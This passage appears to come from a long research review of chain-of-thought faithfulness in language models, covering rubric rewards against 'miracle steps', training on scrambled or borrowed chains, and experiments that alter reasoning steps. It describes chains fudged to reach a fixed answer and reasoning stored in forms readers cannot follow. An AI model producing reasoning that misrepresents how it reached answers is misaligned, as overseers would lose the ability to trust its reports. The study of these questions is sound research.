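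The experiments are consistent with both parts of this account. Wen and colleagues repeated a published training recipe and had an 8-billion-parameter model judge the chains. The share of correct answers with a correct chain rose steadily from the start of training. After 180 training steps, the trained model answered most of the easy training questions correctly nearly every time, yet the judge still found flawed reasoning in a substantial fraction of the responses. Yu and colleagues saw influence and sufficiency fall on many of their puzzles, but this does not contradict Wen and colleagues' results, because a chain can become more correct by a judge's standard without becoming more influential.

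### Rewarding the derivation

Mang and colleagues replaced the reward for correct final answers with a score for the whole solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem. For the pencil problem, a rubric might give points for finding the number sold, subtracting the returns, and connecting the result to the question. Variant A would lose points on both equations, and variant C would lose points for omitting the subtraction.

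Gemini then marked sample solutions, and Mang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict those marks. The predicted mark, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, became the reward. This rubric model scored an F1 of 0.69 at detecting false positives, compared with 0.55 for Qwen3-4B prompted with a description of the six types and 0.38 for an existing model that scores individual steps. However, 17.6% of the solutions to which the rubric model gave full marks were false positives.

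Under the main measure, Verified Pass@N, a problem counts as solved if at least one of N solutions has the correct answer and a derivation that Gemini accepts. On AIME 2024, Verified Pass@1024 was 26.7% for the answer-trained model and 62.6% for the rubric-trained one. Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50.

Guessing a random number from 0 to 999 on each of 1,024 attempts would hit the answer to an AIME problem at least once 64% of the time. The answer-trained model's ordinary Pass@1024 was about 58%, inferred from the published gaps between the verified and ordinary scores, which is no better than random guessing. This is a good reason to interpret Pass@1024 figures with care and to verify derivations. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also found that the gap between automatic and manual scoring persists as the number of sampled solutions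 grows.

The ordinary score also rose with the rubric reward, to about 84%. About 26 of the 36 points gained on the verified score therefore match a rise in problems with at least one correct answer, and the other 10 reflect a smaller share of problems solved only by unsound derivations. Gemini's occasional mistakes also matter more here, because wrongly accepting one solution is enough to count the problem as solved. If a problem has 30 unsound solutions with the correct answer and Gemini has an independent 5% chance of accepting each, it will accept at least one 79% of the time.

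The annotators' labels show a smaller improvement. They rejected 152 of the answer-trained model's 403 correct solutions (38%) and 153 of the rubric-trained model's 457 (33%). The rubric-trained model therefore produced more sound solutions (304 versus 251), but its correct answers were not clearly more trustworthy, because the difference in rejection rates could be due to chance.

This comparison may understate the benefit of the rubric reward, because it counts a harmless slip and a miracle step equally. In one problem, a rule moves a point, and the task is to find where the point was six moves earlier. The answer-trained model mistakenly undoes only two moves but still gets the right answer, because the point returns to its starting place every second move. The rubric-trained model finds that pattern, uses it to derive the answer, and then gets one coordinate wrong in a final check. Both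 solutions count as false positives. Errors of outcome irrelevance rose from 67 to 118 under the rubric reward, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer solutions with more room for small mistakes.

The 71% reduction is based on a count that excludes solutions Gemini gave full marks, on the grounds that the rubric reward could not have corrected them. The count therefore misses any miracle steps that the rubrics fail to detect.

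Gemini also wrote the rubrics, marked the training examples and judged the results. Mang and colleagues found no sign that it favoured the rubric-trained model, since it accepted about 83% of the solutions from each version that people considered sound. They also say that it wrongly rejects very few solutions, but people had accepted 93 (24%) of the 388 it rejected. They acknowledge that the experiment cannot separate the benefit of rubrics from that of learning from a stronger model.

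### Chains written to fit a given answer

In a miracle step, a correct answer follows flawed reasoning. Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) observed the reverse in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, where sound reasoning was followed by a wrong answer. To get realistic examples of pupils' mistakes for testing tutoring systems, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 a problem and a wrong answer and asked it to write the reasoning of a seventh-grade pupil who had made a single plausible mistake.

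In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, receives 5 more, uses 3 and has 12 left. The correct answer is 10, but the target is 4. The chain sets up x − 3 + 5 = 12 and finds x = 10. It then gives the package size as 10 − 6 = 4, with the justification that Julia used 3 of her original spoons. The 6 appears nowhere in the problem and only serves to get from 10 to 4. Ikram and colleagues call this pattern "correct-then-fudge". On the pencil problem, it would be a correct derivation of 76 followed by an unexplained subtraction of 10 to reach 66.

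They describe the pattern as recurring but do not give a separate rate. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, gave its lowest realism score to 23.8% of 26,584 chains, but that score also covers chains with incoherent arithmetic and mistakes no seventh-grader would make. The judge also missed some cases. One chain that passed both the judge and a separate consistency check correctly calculates that a driver must average 90 miles per hour, then gives the speed as 60 because he has already driven at 60.

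The prompt also contained the correct answer, with an instruction not to refer to it. When a chain reaches 10 before changing to 4, the 10 may have come from the prompt, so the experiment does not establish that Claude solved each problem before inventing the unjustified step. But it shows that a model can write such a step to reach an answer fixed in advance, even when explicitly told to make the answer follow naturally from one mistake.

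Ikram and colleagues also removed the final answer from each chain and had a small model complete it. The model, which was trained to continue pupils' reasoning without correcting it, reached the intended wrong answer for only 42.9% of the chains. Some of these failures were the model's errors, since it recovered the pupil's answer only 70.2% of the time on the original set of flawed solutions. Still, many chains that looked like plausible mistakes did not lead to the answer they were supposed to explain.

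Giving a model the correct answer does not guarantee a better chain of thought. When Ling and colleagues gave four models the correct answers to grade-school problems, the chains' ROSCOE scores barely changed. For o4-mini, the score for closeness to the problem text was 0.82 with the answer and 0.83 without it. However, these scores probably would not reflect a step that was fudged to reach the answer.

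## Training experiments in which every step can be checked

Researchers who generate problems with a program do not need human or model judges, because the program also produces the solution and can compare every step with it. They also control the training data, so they can test whether steps have to be valid to be useful by training one model on valid chains and another on chains that are scrambled or taken from other problems.

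### Invalid examples in prompts

Researchers first studied this question by changing prompts. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, rewrote the worked examples in the prompt so that they contained hardly any valid reasoning. The rewritten examples still gave most of the benefit of the originals, provided the steps were relevant and in a sensible order.

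Critics objected that the tasks were too few and too easy. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on BIG-Bench Hard, the hardest tasks from a large collection of tests, and again found similar gains from valid and invalid examples. They also found logical errors in some prompts that earlier researchers had used. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reports that invalid examples barely changed the accuracy of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and concludes that examples mainly show the model what form its output should take.

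Mismatched examples reduce accuracy much more. In an experiment from *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (2022), shuffling the chains among the examples reduced accuracy from 91.7% to 43.8%, and shuffling the answers reduced it to 17.0%. Shuffling the questions, which leaves each chain with its own answer, reduced it only to 73.8%.

Experiments that give models invalid examples provide little evidence about whether a model's own chain has to be valid. The models had already learned to solve such problems in pretraining, and a model can read an invalid example and still write a valid chain. Researchers have to train a model from scratch to control what it has learned.

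### Problems generated with their solutions

In September 2026, Puduppully and colleagues did this with iGSM, a generator of artificial grade-school problems that another group had built to study how models learn to reason. One of its problems, in plainer words, is:

- Each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine).
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea.
- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees.
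- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- How many organs does a salt marsh have?

All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23, so every quantity is a whole number from 0 to 22. The solution has five steps.

| Quantity | Inputs | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| w: ilea per manatee | None | 18 |
| A: manatees per salt marsh | w | 3 + 18 = 21 |
| Q: salivary glands per manatee | A | 21 |
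| m: organs per manatee | Q, w | 21 + 18 = 39, which becomes 16 |
| z: organs per salt marsh | A, m | 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14 |

The generator stores this structure as a dependency graph, with an arrow from each quantity to every quantity calculated from it. No arrow leads from the walruses to the answer, so a solver can ignore them.

A chain is valid if it passes four checks:

1. Every name it uses has an earlier definition.
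2. Every step uses exactly the inputs that the graph prescribes.
3. The arithmetic is correct modulo 23.
4. The chain ends by defining the quantity in the question.

A chain that calculates m as A + w instead of Q + w fails the second check, even though A and Q are both 21.

The checker also misses some errors, because it tests which quantities a step uses but not how the step combines them. Suppose the last step of the manatee chain adds 21 and 16 instead of multiplying them. The sum is 37, which becomes 14, so the chain passes all four checks and even gives the correct answer.

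In a published case, the model had to count the bones in an enclosure with 2 geckos, 1 lizard and 7 crocodiles. In this artificial world, a gecko has 6 bones, a lizard 8 and a crocodile none, so the total is 20. The model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the bones in a crocodile, and got 22. The checker passed the chain because its inputs and arithmetic were correct. This kind of error accounts for all 20 of the wrong answers with "valid" chains on problems with 15 operations, and for 124 of the 132 on problems with 20. If the error leaves the answer unchanged, the checker counts an invalid derivation as valid, so the figures below may miss some invalid derivations.

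### Correct answers from models trained on valid chains

Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, very small by current standards. The training problems had at most 15 operations, and every chain was valid and had no unnecessary steps. The test used 4,096 problems of each length.

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
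| Correct answers that have an invalid chain | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |
| Invalid chains whose fault shows only in comparison with the problem | 95% | 78% | 51% |

The last row covers chains that are well formed and arithmetically correct but use a wrong or made-up quantity, so a reader who saw only the chain would find nothing wrong.

At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid chains. None of these chains failed because of an arithmetic error such as variant A's 12 × 8 = 86. The checker could not parse 352 of them, sometimes because of a small slip. One chain used a capital U after defining only a lowercase u.

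Another 377 used a wrong input. In 234 of these, the wrong input had the same value as the right one, or the step gave the same result anyway. In 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the error. Such coincidences are much more likely in iGSM than in ordinary arithmetic, because iGSM has only 23 possible values and multiplying by zero always gives zero. The 31.6% therefore depends heavily on the task.

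The share of correct answers with invalid chains also depends on the model. The generator's designers reported that their model gave a correct answer with a valid chain on 76.8% of problems with 23 operations, compared with 39.7% in Puduppully and colleagues' experiment. At most about 23% of the designers' correct answers can therefore have had invalid chains. Repeat runs of Puduppully and colleagues' experiment varied less, with shares between 29% and 32%. The share also rose steadily with length, from 12.5% at 21 operations to 21.4% at 22.

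Valid chains with no unnecessary steps don't establish that the model plans which quantities to calculate, although the designers took them as a sign that it does. Every training problem asks for the last quantity in the graph, so a model that always works towards the end of the graph would also avoid unnecessary steps.

To separate the two explanations, Puduppully and colleagues changed only the question in the text. For example, if the question in the manatee problem were about salivary glands, the last two steps would be unnecessary. On problems with 20 operations, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and most of the extra steps came from the solution to the original question. This suggests that the model works towards the end of the graph partly out of habit. But habit can't be the whole explanation, because more than 96% of the correct answers still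 had no unnecessary steps.

### Scrambled and borrowed chains

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on chains that could not be valid, always paired with the correct answer. Some models learned from chains from unrelated problems, and others from chains whose opening sentences were merged into one block of randomly ordered tokens (words and pieces of words). The table gives the share of correct answers.

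| Training chains | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Taken from another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No chain | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

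No chain from the scrambled or borrowed models passed the checker.

The borrowed chains do not seem to have helped. With them, accuracy on problems of familiar length is 82%, compared with 88% for a model that writes no chain. Most of the correct answers are on short problems, with accuracy falling from close to 100% for up to four operations to 20% at fifteen. On longer problems, accuracy is about 17%, while a model that always answered 0 would get about 15%.

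When asked how many bones a shark has, one of these models wrote three steps about canned peas and canned broth that ended in 0, then correctly answered 11. It wrote almost the same steps for a question about newts. The model must have worked out both answers from the questions, without using the chain's contents.

When 30% of the sentences in the chains were scrambled, the model answered 75% of the 15-operation problems correctly, three times as many as the model with no chain. This is good evidence that a chain can help a model without being a valid derivation.

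The scrambled block seems to store intermediate results in a form that the model can use but a reader can't follow. In one published example, the readable part of the chain takes the values 13 and 22 from the block, and both are correct. In another, it takes 5 where it needs 19, and the error carries through to the answer. The scrambling also left the later sentences intact. The "10%" condition affects about 21% of the tokens because it scrambles whole sentences.

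### Searching a maze

The iGSM study follows a similar experiment with mazes. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models with about 380 million parameters to find a path through a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The chain is a log of A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of open cells. At each turn A* closes the open cell with the lowest value of

f = g + h

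and adds the free cells next to it to the list. Here g is the number of moves from the start, and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls, |x − x_goal| + |y − y_goal|.

The checker replays the log and rejects a chain that enters a wall, adds a cell that is not next to the one just closed, closes a cell that is not open, or never reaches the goal. It does not check that the path is the shortest.

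It also reconstructs the path from the log and compares it with the path the model states. This comparison is an exact version of the test for whether a chain leads to its answer. In 8% of its responses, a model trained on valid logs failed this check and no other. These responses are maze versions of variant B, in which a legal search is followed by a different answer.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained two models on loop-free mazes and two on mazes with randomly placed walls. In each pair, one model learned from valid logs and the other from logs taken from other mazes. They then trained all four further by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on the final path and not on the log. The table shows how each model performed on new mazes of the type it was trained on.

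| Mazes and training logs | Correct paths before → after | Valid logs among correct paths before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Loop-free, valid logs | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
| Loop-free, borrowed logs | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Random walls, valid logs | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Random walls, borrowed logs | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

A model trained without logs solved only 10% of the loop-free mazes, so borrowed logs helped a lot on these mazes. In iGSM, however, borrowed chains were slightly worse than no chains.

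Puduppully and colleagues suggest that longer iGSM problems need more calculations in sequence, while the different types of maze all fit in the same grid. That explains why borrowed chains fail on long problems, but not why they help so much in mazes. They may help partly because consistent training data is easier to learn from. As the share of logs borrowed from other mazes rose, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share approached 100%.

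For the model trained on valid logs of loop-free mazes, reinforcement learning improved accuracy and left validity almost unchanged. On random-wall mazes, the share of correct paths with valid logs nearly halved. The share of all mazes with both a correct path and a valid log also fell, from about 46% to 39%, so new solutions with invalid logs don't fully explain the drop. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, saw the share of correct chains grow under answer rewards, so the effect of such rewards on validity seems to depend on the task and the starting model.

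Longer searches had the same effect as longer iGSM problems. In a separate run with fewer training mazes, 88% of correct paths had a valid log for searches of a familiar length, compared with 52% in the group with the longest searches.

### Do the results carry over to pretrained models?

Small models trained only on mazes or iGSM problems are a poor guide to how large pretrained models behave. Puduppully and colleagues say their results do not justify direct conclusions about frontier systems.

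Valmeekam and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters. It solved 98.0% of new loop-free mazes after further training on borrowed logs, compared with 1.3% before. They take this as preliminary evidence that their findings generalise. But training on paths alone gave 99.7%, so the borrowed logs brought no improvement over paths. On mazes with long corridors, the model solved 99.3% after training on valid logs, 76.6% with borrowed logs and 78.2% with paths alone, so only valid logs improved on paths alone for this model. Valmeekam and colleagues note that the model may already have learned to solve mazes in pretraining, which would explain why paths alone were enough.

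Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested pretrained models on questions about a supplied text. Each training chain names the type of question and quotes the relevant fact, so a program can check both. In the incorrect chains, they used a wrong type and a wrong fact but kept the correct answer.

One question was where a man worked while he was also employed at a university from 1965 to 1966. A model trained on incorrect chains quoted a job he held in 1959, then gave the correct answer, a museum where he worked from 1964 to 1975.

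| Test and model | Answers only | Correct chains | Incorrect chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA (overlapping dates), Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO (web searches), Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| bAbI (short stories), Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |

No type of training is best on every dataset. On CoTemp QA and bAbI, training on answers alone does about as well as training on correct or incorrect chains, or better, so these tasks hardly need a chain, and a model can learn to write a wrong fact and ignore it. The results on MARCO are harder to dismiss, because both kinds of chain helped there and correct ones helped more.

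Bhambri and colleagues also found that the most useful chains were not the most readable. In all but one of the models they tested on CoTemp QA, long chains written by DeepSeek R1 gave the highest accuracy. Readers rated the R1 chains about 3.5 out of 5 for ease of understanding, and the short verified chains above 4.5.

### Training on chains with wrong answers

These experiments paired wrong chains with correct answers. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) also tested wrong chains with wrong answers. They had a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, write many solutions to each training problem and sorted the solutions by whether the final answer was correct. They then trained smaller pretrained models on the correct group, the wrong group or solutions written by people. The table gives the highest test accuracy each model reached during training. There are no human solutions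 for Countdown, a task in which the model must combine a few given numbers to reach a target.

| Test and model | Human solutions | Chains with wrong answers | Chains with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| Countdown, Gemma-2-2B | None | 16% | 36% |

Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that chains written by a related model resemble the text the smaller model would produce itself, which makes them easier to learn from. To test this, they had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions to the MATH training problems. Accuracy rose from 17% to 20% for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 30% to 37% for a 9-billion-parameter model.

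The other explanation is that a chain with a wrong answer may contain mostly sound steps. Six of ten sampled Gemma-2-27B chains with wrong answers had only minor problems, while four of ten chains with correct answers were fundamentally flawed.

One of the flawed chains counts the ways to choose four courses out of six when English and at least one of two mathematics courses are required. It counts three combinations three times each and misses the other six, so its total of 9 is correct by accident.

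These results therefore do not show that invalid reasoning is good training material. On Countdown, where the same model generated both groups of chains, training on the chains with correct answers gave scores 16 to 20 points higher for all three models tested.

Chandra and colleagues also had Gemma-2-27B write completely flawed solutions with invented formulas and false lemmas. When these made up a quarter of the training data and chains with correct answers made up the rest, the 2-billion-parameter model reached 18% on MATH500, about the same as when it was trained on human solutions. When all the chains were flawed, its score fell from 12% before this training to 8%.

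## Altering a step and letting the model continue

Training experiments control the chains a model learns from. A researcher can also interfere with a chain that a trained model has written and watch how the model continues. The procedure has four stages:

1. The model answers a question with a chain of thought, and the researcher keeps the chain only if the answer is correct.
2. The researcher changes one step.
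3. The researcher deletes everything after that step.
4. The model continues from the altered text until it reaches a new answer.

In the pencil problem, suppose the researcher changes 96 to 86. The model then sees the question and "12 × 8 = 86", and there are three main ways it can continue:

- It ignores the change and writes "96 − 20 = 76" without comment.
- It corrects the change: "Wait, 12 × 8 is 96. 96 − 20 = 76."
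- It carries the error forward and writes "86 − 20 = 66".

The answer changes only in the third continuation, where it depends on the altered step. The model could also write "86 − 20 = 76", which would recreate variant A.

Deleting the later steps stops the model from copying the 76 from the original chain. Experiments that alter a finished chain and require an immediate answer test something different, because the model cannot correct the error in further written steps.

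### Early experiments

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the chain of thought of a 175-billion-parameter chat model in four ways. They cut the chain off after each sentence and asked the model for its answer. They had another model insert a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there. They also had another model paraphrase the opening sentences, and the original model again continued from there. Finally, they replaced the whole chain with filler text made up of rows of dots.

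The table shows the results of the first two changes on eight multiple-choice tests. Each score is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged across all the points where the researchers cut the chain or inserted a mistake.

| Test | Accuracy without → with a chain | Score for cutting | Score for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% → 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% → 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
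| MMLU (examinations in 57 subjects) | 68% → 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% → 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% → 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% → 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% → 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% → 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The chain influences many answers to algebra questions but very few to easy science questions. It can also influence answers without making them much more accurate. On LogiQA, the chain raises accuracy by only one point, yet the model's answers depend on it more there than on any other test except AQuA.

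The scores for mistakes probably include some answer changes that the mistakes did not cause. The model generated its words partly at random, so continuing even an unaltered chain a second time could produce a different answer.

Multiple-choice options can also hide an altered step's influence on the answer. One AQuA problem says that 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, and asks what share of the population owns at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and picked 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as choosing the nearest option, but 7.2% is slightly nearer to 6%. A model that did choose the nearest option would have given the correct answer, and the test would have missed the influence of the false number.

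Filler text did not raise accuracy on any test, so having more text to process before answering does not by itself explain the benefit of a chain. Paraphrased chains gave about the same accuracy as the originals, which counts against the idea that their exact wording carries hidden information useful to the model. A later test, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), replaces the chain with a single "..." as filler and classifies the chain as unfaithful if the answer stays the same.

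### Does influence fall as models grow?

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues measured how often a model's answer changed between responding with and without a chain of thought, a test that takes less compute. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, answers changed less often as models grew and as the problems became easier. They concluded that a less capable model may be the better choice when a faithful explanation matters.

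The measure is inherently tied to accuracy. On ARC Easy, the large model answers 96% of questions correctly both with and without a chain. The two answers must therefore agree on at least 92% of questions, however the model uses its chain.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three other families of models and found similar trends in some of them. They also found a flaw at the lower end. A weak model that always picks option A gives the same answer with and without a chain, and the measure counts this as unfaithfulness. Their correction is

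corrected score = share of answers unchanged by the chain / share of letters unchanged by shuffling the options

where the second share comes from answers without a chain. The correction removed most of the apparent unfaithfulness of the weak models. It also made the dependence on accuracy plain, since a straight line through accuracy now accounted for 74% of the variation in the score, compared with 2.5% before. Bentham and colleagues therefore doubt that the measure says much about faithfulness.

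### Seven kinds of change on three models

Jia and Mu's *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (September 2026) reported a much larger experiment with the continuation procedure. They gave their main model, Gemma-2-9B, 11,390 questions from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, and kept the 7,691 it answered correctly in at least three steps. They then altered a step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through each chain and labelled 21,238 continuations.

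The model always generated its most probable next word, which removed the random variation that affected the earlier experiment. An unaltered chain would therefore normally produce the original answer.

The table shows how often Gemma carried each kind of change forward to a wrong answer.

| Change | What the altered step does | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic change | Uses a different number | 8.6% | Not used | Not used |
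| Operation swap | Replaces + with −, for example | 2.6% | Not used | Not used |
| Confidence injection | Asserts a wrong answer with certainty | Not used | 31.0% | 43.8% |
| Wrong elimination | Rules out the correct answer | Not used | 26.4% | 43.4% |
| Reversed logic | Flips a conclusion | Not used | 24.5% | 43.5% |
| False analogy | Adds a misleading comparison | Not used | 20.5% | 41.3% |
| Premise contradiction | Denies a fact | Not used | 8.5% | 32.4% |
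| All changes | | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |

Gemma's ordinary accuracy falls in the same order, from 86.5% on GSM8K to 74.8% on MMLU and 57.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu conclude that a chain changes from "decorative" to "load-bearing" as a task gets harder for the model. They repeated the experiment on two other small models, Llama-3.1-8B and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Each cell below gives ordinary accuracy, then the share of errors carried forward.

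| Test | Gemma | Llama | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5%, 3.9% | 55.3%, 12.4% | 38.5%, 5.1% |
| MMLU | 74.8%, 22.3% | 40.8%, 62.8% | 52.4%, 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9%, 40.9% | 40.1%, 65.5% | 20.2%, 16.8% |

Llama follows the same pattern as Gemma, but accuracy can't fully explain it. Llama is about as accurate on GSM8K as Gemma is on BIG-Bench Hard, yet Llama carries forward 12.4% of errors and Gemma 40.9%.

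DeepSeek carries few errors forward on any test, and the rate at which it does so does not rise or fall with its accuracy. Jia and Mu attribute the low rates to self-checking that the model learned in training. The set-up may also have contributed, because Jia and Mu altered only the numbered steps that DeepSeek writes after its main reasoning. If that reasoning stayed in the model's context, the correct answer was already there.

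The best evidence that difficulty affects how often models carry errors forward comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, where every question has four options and the steps are altered in the same ways. Gemma carried forward 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology, where its accuracy is 93%, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where its accuracy is 36%.

Some of that rise may occur because the models' answers change easily, rather than because the models follow false steps. Suppose Gemma either knows the answer to a college mathematics question or guesses among the four options. An accuracy of 36% would then mean that nearly 60% of its correct answers were guesses. Any disturbance could change a guess. Altering the wording of a step without making it false would help distinguish between the two explanations.

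Jia and Mu checked whether the continuations reused words that appeared only in the altered step. Continuations that ended in wrong answers reused these words more often than those that ignored the change, but on MMLU the shares were only 3.8% and 1.9%.

### Ignoring, correcting and the judge's instructions

Jia and Mu sorted the continuations by keyword, then used a language model, Claude Haiku, to judge the cases that keywords could not settle. They report that across the three tests, Gemma ignored 45.3% of changes, corrected 26.9% and carried 27.8% forward.

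Whether a continuation counts as ignoring or correcting the altered step depends on the judge's instructions. Suppose the altered step is "12 × 8 = 86" and the model continues with "96 − 20 = 76", using the right number without mentioning the wrong one. This counts as an implicit correction under the main instructions but as ignoring the change under a stricter version. Among continuations that reached the correct answer, the share labelled as ignoring the change ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of the instructions.

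The carry-forward rate did not change, because it depends on whether the final answer is wrong. The researchers gave the judge only the continuations that did not carry an error forward, so changing the judge's instructions could not have affected the rate. The constant rate therefore does not confirm that the wrong answers are labelled correctly.

Two people then labelled 500 continuations. They agreed on 97.4% of them, and on all of them when deciding only whether an error had carried forward. Of 119 continuations originally labelled as corrections, people judged that 86 ignored the change. The reported correction rate of 26.9% is therefore probably much too high.

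On BIG-Bench Hard, people confirmed only 21 of the 35 continuations that the program had marked as carrying an error forward. In the other 14, the model had given the correct answer, but the program had misread it, usually by picking up a stray letter "A". If people confirmed the same 60% across the whole test, the carry-forward rate would fall from 40.9% to about 25%, close to MMLU's 22.3%. In a random sample, people found errors carried forward in 6 of 25 continuations on BIG-Bench Hard and 4 of 27 on MMLU, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

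The procedure can also produce false positives. When Jia and Mu inserted statements such as "the answer is X" into Llama's GSM8K chains, the model stopped writing in 97.7% of cases. They labelled these empty continuations as errors carried forward but left them out of the main results.

### How much does difficulty explain?

Jia and Mu also estimated how much of the variation in whether an error carries forward comes from difficulty and how much from the type of change, numerical or verbal. They added 7,346 continuations, including verbal changes on GSM8K and numerical changes on harder tasks, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the probability that an error carries forward. Difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the reduction in deviance (the usual measure of poor fit), type of change for 0.8%, and the interaction between them for 0.4%.

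These are shares of the variation between continuations that the regression explains, which is about 11% of the total. The published rates imply a total deviance of about 32,000, of which the regression explains about 3,600.

The 98.8% figure is also hard to reconcile with the study's own arithmetic task. Jia and Mu tried both types of change on the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard.

| Type of change | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
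|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Verbal | 6.5% | 18.6% |

On multistep arithmetic, changing the type raises the carry-forward rate by 46 points while the task stays the same. Difficulty cannot explain that gap.

The regression attributes so little to type because the highest of its four difficulty levels contains only numerical changes to multistep arithmetic. It therefore attributes the high rate of 64.5% to difficulty, even though verbal changes to the same task had one of the lowest rates in BIG-Bench Hard. Entering difficulty into the regression before type raises the share for type only to 2.9%, because the top level still contains no verbal changes.

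In a regression that gives equal weight to the four cells in the table, difficulty accounts for about two thirds of the explained deviance, type for between a fifth and a quarter, and the interaction for a tenth. Difficulty is still the largest factor, but type is no longer negligible.

Numerical changes sometimes have less effect than verbal ones. They carried forward less often on logical expressions (18.9% against 22.6%) and on counting objects (16.2% against 24.2%). In abstract algebra, verbal changes carried forward 49.5% of the time, while the rates for numerical changes in the four MMLU subjects tested were between 7.4% and 18.6%. Jia and Mu suggest that a wrong number matters when the answer depends on calculating with it, and is easy to ignore otherwise. That seems right, so a low carry-forward rate may show only that the researcher altered something unimportant to the answer.

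The size of a numerical error matters much less. Adding one to a number had about the same effect as doubling it and adding three, with rates of 5.9% to 8.6% on GSM8K and 64.5% to 68.1% on multistep arithmetic.

### Five kinds of corruption and larger models

The models in that experiment were small, but Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, tested 13 models, from one with 3 billion parameters to leading commercial systems. They gave each model the beginning of a GSM8K solution, either intact or corrupted, and asked it to finish. They used 100 problems for each kind of corruption.

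| Corruption | Example | Average fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | 9 × 4 = 15 | 18.0 |
| Changed units | Seconds where the problem uses minutes | 8.6 |
| False authority | "The problem author thinks" 14 − 12 = 4 | 2.8 |
| Skipped steps | Jumps from an early step to "Therefore, the answer is:" | 2.2 |
| Extra steps | Adds irrelevant facts about birth years | 0.4 |

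The averages hide large differences between models. With wrong arithmetic, accuracy fell from 80% to 22% for Ministral 3B, from 96% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 99% to 92% for GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each scored one point higher with the error than without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Wrong arithmetic affected larger models much less than smaller ones, but size made almost no difference with extra steps, which hardly affected even the small models. These trends are rough estimates because Aravindan and Kejriwal had to guess the sizes of the commercial models. The figures for changed units should also be read with caution, because many of the questions do not make clear which unit the answer should be in. For example, "9,600 seconds" is a correct duration and counts as wrong only when the question asks for minutes.

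These solutions came with the dataset, so the experiment tests whether a model relies on reasoning it did not generate. This may be why Llama 3.1 8B lost 35 points here but carried forward only 12.4% of errors when Jia and Mu altered its own GSM8K chains. The two experiments also used different alterations, and only the second was restricted to questions the model had already solved.

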